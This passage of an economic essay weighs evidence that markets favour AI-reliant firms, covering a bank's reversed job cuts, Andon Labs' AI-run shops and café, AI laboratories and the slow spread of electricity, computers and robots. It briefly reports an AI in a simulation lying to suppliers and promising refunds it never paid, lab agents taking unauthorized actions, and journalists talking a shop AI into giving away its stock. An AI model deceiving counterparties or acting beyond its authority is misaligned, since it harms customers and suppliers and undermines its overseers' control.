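If the union had not challenged the claim about the 2,000 calls, researchers might have cited it as another success for AI. People with first-hand knowledge of the work rarely challenge companies' claims about AI.

Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs" (The Nightly, *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). Companies do use AI this way, but an honest mistake seems more likely here, because a bank that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to cut staff whose work it then needed to cover with overtime.

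The bank's managers mistakenly decided that it could do without 45 employees, while the bot only routed calls. Like the programmers in METR's first trial, the managers overestimated how much AI had helped.

Commonwealth Bank could reverse the job cuts cheaply because the review took only about three weeks and it could still offer the employees their jobs. After a year, it would have had to recruit and train replacements. The reversal doesn't mean that the bank gave up the bot, and by December 2025 it was describing its plans for the technology in *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025).

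The case provides almost no evidence about selection among banks, because forty-five jobs are too few to affect the market share of Australia's largest bank, whichever way the decision had gone.

### Shops and a café under AI management

The businesses closest to BCG's imaginary company without employees are some small shops and a café that Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has set up to test AI agents. Andon Labs ran the first shops with Anthropic in an experiment called Project Vend.

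| | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Anthropic's San Francisco office | Anthropic's offices in three cities | San Francisco | Stockholm |
| Reported or opened | Reported June 2025 | Reported December 2025 | Opened April 2026 | Opened April 2026 |
| AI model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Claude models, including Fable 5 | Google's Gemini, later an OpenAI model |
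| What the AI decided | Stock, prices, discounts | The same, but a person checked purchases | Stock, prices, hiring, shifts | Menu, suppliers, hiring |
| Result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end | $20,000 in sales in five months, with AI costs about as high | Fewer than 10 sales on most days in November |

The first shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions, which told the AI to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The AI found suppliers well enough but traded poorly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also offered a discount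 to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the AI to run such a business.

In the second phase, newer models and better tools made the shops more successful. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one of the most effective changes was making the AI follow procedures. It had to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. The shops did better when their owners tightened the AI's instructions, whereas Hendrycks imagines companies loosening instructions as AI improves.

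Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which had more real authority than NetDragon's Tang Yu seems to have had. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the AI executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the business may have begun to make money despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt that companies can safely replace human review with review by a similar AI.

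The AI remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded the AI running a machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. Office jokers try harder to fool an AI than ordinary customers do, but a profitable weakness would eventually attract people with worse intentions.

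Andon Labs then gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 remained after five months. The shop was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

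The shop has probably lost more than the $40,000 missing from its budget. Its rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or $37,500 over five months, and the AI cost about $20,000. The missing $40,000 and the shop's sales add up to only $60,000, so rent and AI would leave almost nothing for stock or the wages of two employees. Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the costs separately.

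Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to undercut human workers because companies can copy it for the price of computing power. This shop paid about $4,000 a month for that computing power, as much as it took in sales. If BCG is right that the cost of using AI falls roughly tenfold a year, then a year later equally capable software would cost the shop about $400 a month, but it would still price books at nearly twice the normal rate.

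People made or approved some of the most important decisions at these businesses, which Fortune (2026) describes as having no human decision-makers. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), staff at Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for its policies and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, so the decision was delegated at the approval level at most.

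Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, welcomed the AI's friendliness to employees but said more ruthless models had made more money in tests. If that holds in real markets, competition could favor less agreeable systems than the domesticated ones Boudry and Friederich expect. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that in an earlier vending machine simulation, an AI promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. A real shop that did this would risk lawsuits and lost customers, which a simulation may leave out.

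Early reports can be misleading, as the café in Stockholm shows. In May 2026, a month after the café opened, the payments news site PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The same month, AP reported that the café had less than $5,000 left of more than $21,000, although much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Its AI manager, Mona, had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café.

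*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was spending at least as much on AI as it earned on many days. Mona had noticed over the summer that some pastries went unsold, and had stopped ordering any fresh food, which presumably cut waste to almost nothing. But a barista told reporters that groups came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left, some saying they would never return (Kenh14, *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI*, 2026).

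Those customers presumably had lunch somewhere else, which would be a small but direct example of business moving from a firm that relied on AI to another firm. But the café is hard to find and has little signage, so a human manager might have struggled too. Many new cafés lose money, and Branwen's warning against reading much into one failed company applies here.

Profit also matters less to Andon Labs than to an ordinary owner. Its founders say they want to learn what AI can handle, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing the startup. An owner who depended on the income would probably have put a person in charge by the summer. That would have been easy, because each business is small and already has employees who know it, though getting out of the three-year lease would be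 harder.

These experiments suggest that newer models manage better, but the comparison isn't fair. The office shops paid no storefront rent and had customers who enjoyed the novelty, while the later businesses had leases, employees and nearby competitors.

### AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI look like the strongest evidence that markets select for AI-reliant firms. Anthropic, for example, seems to have handed much of its work to AI and been rewarded by the market. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August. The company's revenue rose steeply over the same period.

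The link between Anthropic's reliance on Claude and its revenue growth is weak. Anthropic produced the figures and sells the technology they describe, so the figures also serve as advertising. More importantly, demand for AI would have raised its revenue no matter how few decisions it left to Claude.

Anthropic also reports a smaller effect on its research than the 80 percent figure might suggest. In a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), it said it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. A smaller speedup could still be a large advantage in a close race, but the share of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much faster a company advances.

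The 80 and 26 percent figures also do not measure how many decisions Anthropic leaves to Claude, because programmers can reject its code and people supervise the research it leads.

Evidence of selection would require a rival with equally good models that kept more of the work in human hands and lost customers as a result. There may be no such rival, because the leading laboratories all use their own models heavily. But if heavy reliance on AI brings a lasting advantage, it could well appear first among laboratories, because they can use a new model before anyone else can rent it. Patel's argument that private AI would let some firms pull ahead fits laboratories better than a parcel company.

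Reversal would hurt a laboratory much more than it hurt Klarna or Commonwealth Bank. If Anthropic's programmers had to write all of its code themselves again, they would produce far less, and some might leave, as the refusals in METR's second trial suggest. Keeping the AI-written code but having people approve every change would also slow the company down, because its employees already have more output to read than they have time for. Laboratories have accepted such delays when the danger seemed serious enough. In 2026, they paused some of their work because AI agents had taken unauthorized actions. The share of code written by AI doesn't account for these pauses, which are a drawback of delegating work to it.

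## How earlier technologies spread and which firms they displaced

AI has so far had weak measured effects on most firms that use it. Nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity, and listed adopters' revenue has barely outgrown that of similar companies. Either AI does little for most firms or its benefits take years to appear. A delay is plausible, because steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity much. But a technology that never raises productivity much would also have weak effects in its early years, so the results so far don't show which explanation is right.

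### Steam, electricity and computers

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power's gains came only after 1830 (cited in IMF 2025), about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first only a small part of the economy used steam, and employers had to move workers into factories to benefit from it.

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies were filling their offices with computers, yet growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labor and capital that produce it) had fallen from about 1.4 percent a year between 1890 and 1966 to 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989.

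The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric power to explain this puzzle, which economists call the Solow paradox. He made the comparison in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) and returned to it in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). David argued that the gains from computers were real but that the transition would be long and expensive. Some other economists thought that the statistics were missing the gains, and others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers.

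Thomas Edison introduced central power stations for lighting in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still provided less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and it passed 50 percent only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity also surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

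Factory layout explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and belts and used each motor to drive a group of machines. This added equipment without changing how people worked. The large savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then place machines wherever the work required and redesign the whole building.

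David's account gives two causes of delay. One is that few factories had electric power at first, so even large gains in those factories hardly raised national productivity. If a technology spreads along an S-shaped curve, adoption is fastest around the halfway point, so its largest effect on productivity growth comes around then or later. This could explain why AI has done little for national productivity while fewer than a quarter of American firms use it, but not why the firms that do use it have gained so little.

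The other cause, that owners had electric motors but hadn't yet rearranged their factories, could explain it. A shop whose clerks use a chatbot to draft replies but otherwise work as before resembles a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts.

American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, and economists attribute much of the recovery to computers. But David warned against using the comparison as a forecast. He wrote that the comparison could show that 1990 was too early to be disappointed with computers, but could not show that a surge in productivity had to follow or when it would come.

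Comparing AI with electricity also favors the optimists. People choose electricity because it succeeded, and they seldom compare AI with technologies that businesses bought and then abandoned. David describes one of these, the dedicated word processor, a machine built only to produce documents. It sold well in the 1970s, but personal computers replaced it in the mid-1980s. A law firm that had reorganized its typing around these machines would have had to reorganize again a few years later.

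### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modeled the delay in a way that economists can apply to data. A firm that adopts an important technology also has to train staff, redesign procedures and develop new products. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later, but national statistics mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and later rises faster than true productivity, forming a rough J on a graph.

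Suppose the parcel company Ash has 100 employees, who each deliver 10 parcels a day. Ash buys AI software, and 10 employees spend a year redesigning the routes and training their colleagues instead of delivering parcels. This work is worth as much as the deliveries they would have made.

| | Before | Year of reorganization | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees delivering parcels | 100 | 90 | 100 |
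| Employees reorganizing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Parcels a day | 1,000 | 900 | 1,100 |
| Parcels per employee | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| The same, counting reorganization as output | 10 | 10 | 11 |

A statistician who counts only parcels sees productivity fall by 10 percent and then jump by 22 percent. If the statistician also counted the new routes as part of Ash's output, productivity would stay level and then rise by 10 percent.

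The dip would look the same if the new routes turned out to be useless. Ash would still deliver 900 parcels during the reorganization, then return to 1,000. Nobody can tell a good investment from a wasted one until the output after the reorganization is known, so low productivity among AI users is not by itself a sign that gains are coming.

The dip can also affect which firms the market selects. Customers still want the 100 parcels a day that Ash has stopped delivering, and its rival Birch may deliver them instead. For a while, the market could favor the company that did not adopt AI, and an adopter with little money might fail before it benefits.

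For computers and software, the hidden investment was large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official statistics showed. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004 and judged that AI's effect on measured productivity was still small but growing. They made that judgment years before companies were using language models.

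### American factories that adopted AI early

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve inside individual businesses. They used two Census Bureau surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, and financial records for tens of thousands of manufacturers. The AI they studied was older than ChatGPT and included cameras that detect defects, software that predicts machine breakdowns, and vehicles that guide themselves around a plant.

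Even in 2021, few plants relied heavily on AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI. The rate was around 8 percent when weighted by how heavily the plants used it.

The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. A plant one standard deviation higher on this index, a substantial difference in use, had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity than a similar plant. The comparison accounted for other software, management, equipment and the share of employees with degrees. AI use was weakly linked to plants' earlier performance, which makes it less likely that the result arose because struggling plants turned to AI for help.

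Another method gave a far larger loss, about 44 percent. It used an instrument, as did the studies based on firms' ties to universities. Here the instrument was whether the plant's manager had said that a lack of AI expertise was holding back adoption. McElheran and colleagues apply this estimate only to plants whose AI use depended on having such expertise.

Even for those plants, the figure deserves little weight. The method in effect divides a productivity difference between two groups of plants by the difference in their AI use, which was only about 8 percent. If something other than AI caused a productivity gap of a few percent, the method would produce a very large estimate of AI's effect. The abstract of the Census Bureau's earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the abstract of the December 2025 draft no longer uses that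 phrase.

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because several other measures changed along with it. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, and their profits fell. These manufacturers seem to have suffered real disruption, whereas Ash's loss in the parcel example is partly an illusion, because the statistician ignores the new routes.

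Later results were better. From 2017 to 2021, labor productivity at younger plants grew by about 2 percent more for each standard deviation increase in AI use. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent.

But these figures cover only businesses that survived. If ten plants adopt AI, two close and the other eight grow by 5 percent, a study of the survivors will show 5 percent growth, although the ten plants together have shrunk by 16 percent. The researchers also don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't say when the losses turn into gains.

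Older plants suffered most of the losses. Many had given up structured management practices, such as tracking production targets and key performance figures, which accounts for roughly half of their drop in productivity. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly at established firms.

The difference between young and old plants is some of the better evidence that AI's benefits are delayed rather than absent. If AI were of little use, young and old businesses should benefit about equally little, but if reorganization is the obstacle, the businesses with the least to reorganize should benefit first. Studies of newer AI fit the delay explanation fairly well. The software company that doubled its programmers' output gained most in its newer code, and the large revenue gains in the INSEAD trial were at startups.

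### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced but people and organizations keep most of the control, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs. This view contradicts both steps of the competitive argument, since firms would have time to adapt and would keep people in charge.

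*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan for the World Bank, divides a technology's progress into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early use, and the adaptation of organizations and laws. Its example is programming. Language models are the method, and AI code editors are the product. Individuals then begin making simple apps, and in the last stage people might have software tailored to each of them. Faster progress in methods does little to speed up the adaptation of organizations and laws.

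Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it for anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American Medical Association surveys in which most doctors used AI, though much of this use was for work such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

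Their other example is weaker. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on a given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and use of the better reasoning models rose dramatically because users no longer had to select them. Diffusion can evidently speed up suddenly after a slow start, without any reorganization.

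The guide also helps explain why managers might feel pressure to adopt AI before any rival has beaten them. New AI tools reach everyone immediately, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and others keep telling them that they will be left behind if they don't. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet before they had to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the constant need to decide about AI makes its adoption feel much faster than it is.

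They also describe competition that gives neither side an advantage. In legal services, for instance, both sides in a dispute may use AI to produce more documents, so each lawyer needs it to keep up. AI would then spread through the profession without moving clients from one firm to another.

The thesis that AI is a normal technology is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "as much a prescription as a prediction", and say that no single breakthrough should make anyone doubt it. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would also significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. By autumn 2026, agents could do a good deal of programming with little preparation, but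 the agents running Andon Labs' shop and café still needed a lot of help.

### Why AI might spread faster

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Any technology that starts slowly would look much the same in its first few years, whatever happened afterwards.

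Critics made a similar objection to David. The economist Jack Triplett argued that the history of electricity was no guide to computers, because computers were getting cheaper so much faster. David replied with estimates that the price of computing services had fallen by 7.9 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, against 7 percent a year for electric power from 1899 to 1948. That reply would not hold for AI if the cost of using it falls about tenfold a year, as BCG says.

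AI also needs less new equipment. A factory owner who switched to electricity had to buy motors and eventually put up a new building, whereas most firms rent AI by subscription, often from suppliers whose software they already use. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues estimate in *AI, productivity, and work* that added capital accounts for only about 15 percent of the near-term productivity gains that finance executives credit to AI. By contrast, added capital was central to the gains from computers in the 1990s.

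AI agents may reduce the last obstacle, reorganization. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory's layout, but an agent can read a company's old procedures, connect two programs that don't share data, and write instructions for staff. It can also use the same email and forms as a person, so a firm might give it a job without redesigning the job first.

David's deeper answer to Triplett, that the pace of adoption depends on how hard it is to change everything around the technology, still has some force. Cheaper AI doesn't shorten a three-year lease, a licensing process or a dispute over who is responsible for a mistake. Even Anthropic's employees can't read everything their agents write. So AI will probably spread faster than electricity did, but its lower price gives little reason to expect every step to speed up.

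If these arguments are right, they also weaken the claim that companies that hold out will fail, because a company that waited could catch up quickly by renting the same tools.

### Robots in France and Spain

Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied the displacement caused by industrial robots in *Competing with Robots* (2020), using data on 55,390 French manufacturing firms. Only 598 of the firms, about 1 percent, adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for 20 percent of manufacturing employment.

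Firms that adopted robots became more productive, produced more and hired more people. They grew at the expense of their competitors, which shrank. Overall, greater robot adoption was associated with lower employment.

Total employment can easily fall even when a firm that adopts robots hires more workers. Suppose an adopter with 200 employees hires 10 percent more, adding 20 jobs, while its rivals, with 800 employees between them, cut their staff by 4 percent, eliminating 32. Researchers who followed only the adopter would conclude that robots create jobs, and would miss the business stealing, in which the adopter takes sales from its rivals.

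Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021) found much the same in *Robots and Firms*, which follows Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Robots raised adopters' output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and their employment by about 10 percent. Labor's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Firms that didn't adopt robots lost a substantial number of jobs, and workers moved from them to the adopters.

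Firms that adopted robots already differed from other firms before adoption, as AI adopters do. In Spain, they were already larger and more productive, although firms with more skilled workers were less likely to buy robots. The Spanish study accounted for these differences, but a study of this kind can't rule out that something else happened at the same time as adoption, such as an adopter winning a large contract from a rival.

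Still, the pattern in the two countries is much closer to selection than anything researchers have found for AI. An output gain of 20 to 25 percent over four years is about 5 percent a year, while the estimated revenue gain for listed companies that use AI is 0.7 percentage points a year and could be zero. Even with robots, the process is gradual, since a firm that kept growing 5 percent a year faster than an equal rival would take about 14 years to become twice as large.

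### Whether the winners gave up human decisions

The robot studies therefore show that firms that adopt a productive technology can take business from firms that don't. The competitive argument also holds that firms win by letting machines decide, and the studies offer almost no support for that. A welding robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. Managers still decided what to make, what to charge and whom to hire, both at the French and Spanish firms that adopted robots and at the firms that shrank.

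Firms that adopted electric motors also kept people in charge. David describes computers as an increasingly essential aid to decisions by middle and senior managers, but the managers still made the decisions. For most of industrial history, firms couldn't have handed their decisions to machines, so the lack of past winners that did so isn't evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' prediction. But anyone who supports the prediction with looms, steam engines or robots is relying on cases in which the winners kept people in charge.

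The early AI adopters in American manufacturing are a slightly better precedent, because some of their systems made recommendations or decisions. When the Census Bureau tested its survey, plant managers objected to the suggestion that such a system might choose its own objectives, and the bureau added to its definition of AI that humans determine the objective. These managers apparently didn't think they were handing over control.

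The losses at older plants are weak evidence against giving up control. Tracking targets and performance figures is a large part of how managers supervise a factory, and the plants that dropped these practices lost productivity. But they may have dropped them in the confusion of a difficult project, without handing any decisions to the software. Studies of software that sets prices or chooses stock provide better evidence, and they have found gains from some kinds of delegation and losses from others.

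### How to tell a delay from a lack of effect

Because electrification took forty years, people who expect large benefits from AI can always argue that more time is needed. The claim that the benefits are delayed is testable only if it includes a date by which they should appear. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument that firms can adopt AI without most of the reorganization that electrification required. If agents fit easily into existing firms, large gains should appear soon, and comparisons with the 1890s don't explain their absence.

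The first useful results should come in early 2027. According to Baslandze and colleagues, finance executives' forecasts implied that AI would raise revenue per worker by about 1.8 percent in 2026, three times the gain for 2025. If the actual 2026 figure is close to that, it will support the view that AI's gains are delayed. If revenue again lags well behind the gains executives perceive, it will seem more likely that they are overestimating AI.

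Under the J-curve, a large future gain requires a large hidden investment today, in staff time if not in cash. Researchers can also check whether firms are making that investment. A firm that spends a dollar a day per employee on chatbots and changes nothing else isn't in the dip of a J-curve and has no reason to expect a surge. Surveys could ask how many hours employees spend redesigning their work around AI. If the answer is almost none, the weak effects so far are probably about what such a small investment would produce.

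The most direct test tracks firms by the number of years since they adopted AI. If the benefits are delayed, firms that reorganized around AI in 2023 should outperform similar firms that did so in 2025, and the gap should widen as the benefits arrive. If AI does little, the gap should stay near zero. The comparison has to include firms that closed during the period.

Younger American plants showed gains within about four years of the first Census survey. On the same schedule, firms that relied heavily on language models by 2024 should be growing visibly faster by 2028, and firms that gave agents real authority in 2026 should be doing so by 2030. These dates are rough because they rest on only one study of older technology. But AI is supposed to be quicker to install than machine vision on a production line, so if its heaviest users still haven't outgrown their closest rivals by 2030, a small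 effect will be a much more plausible explanation than a long delay.
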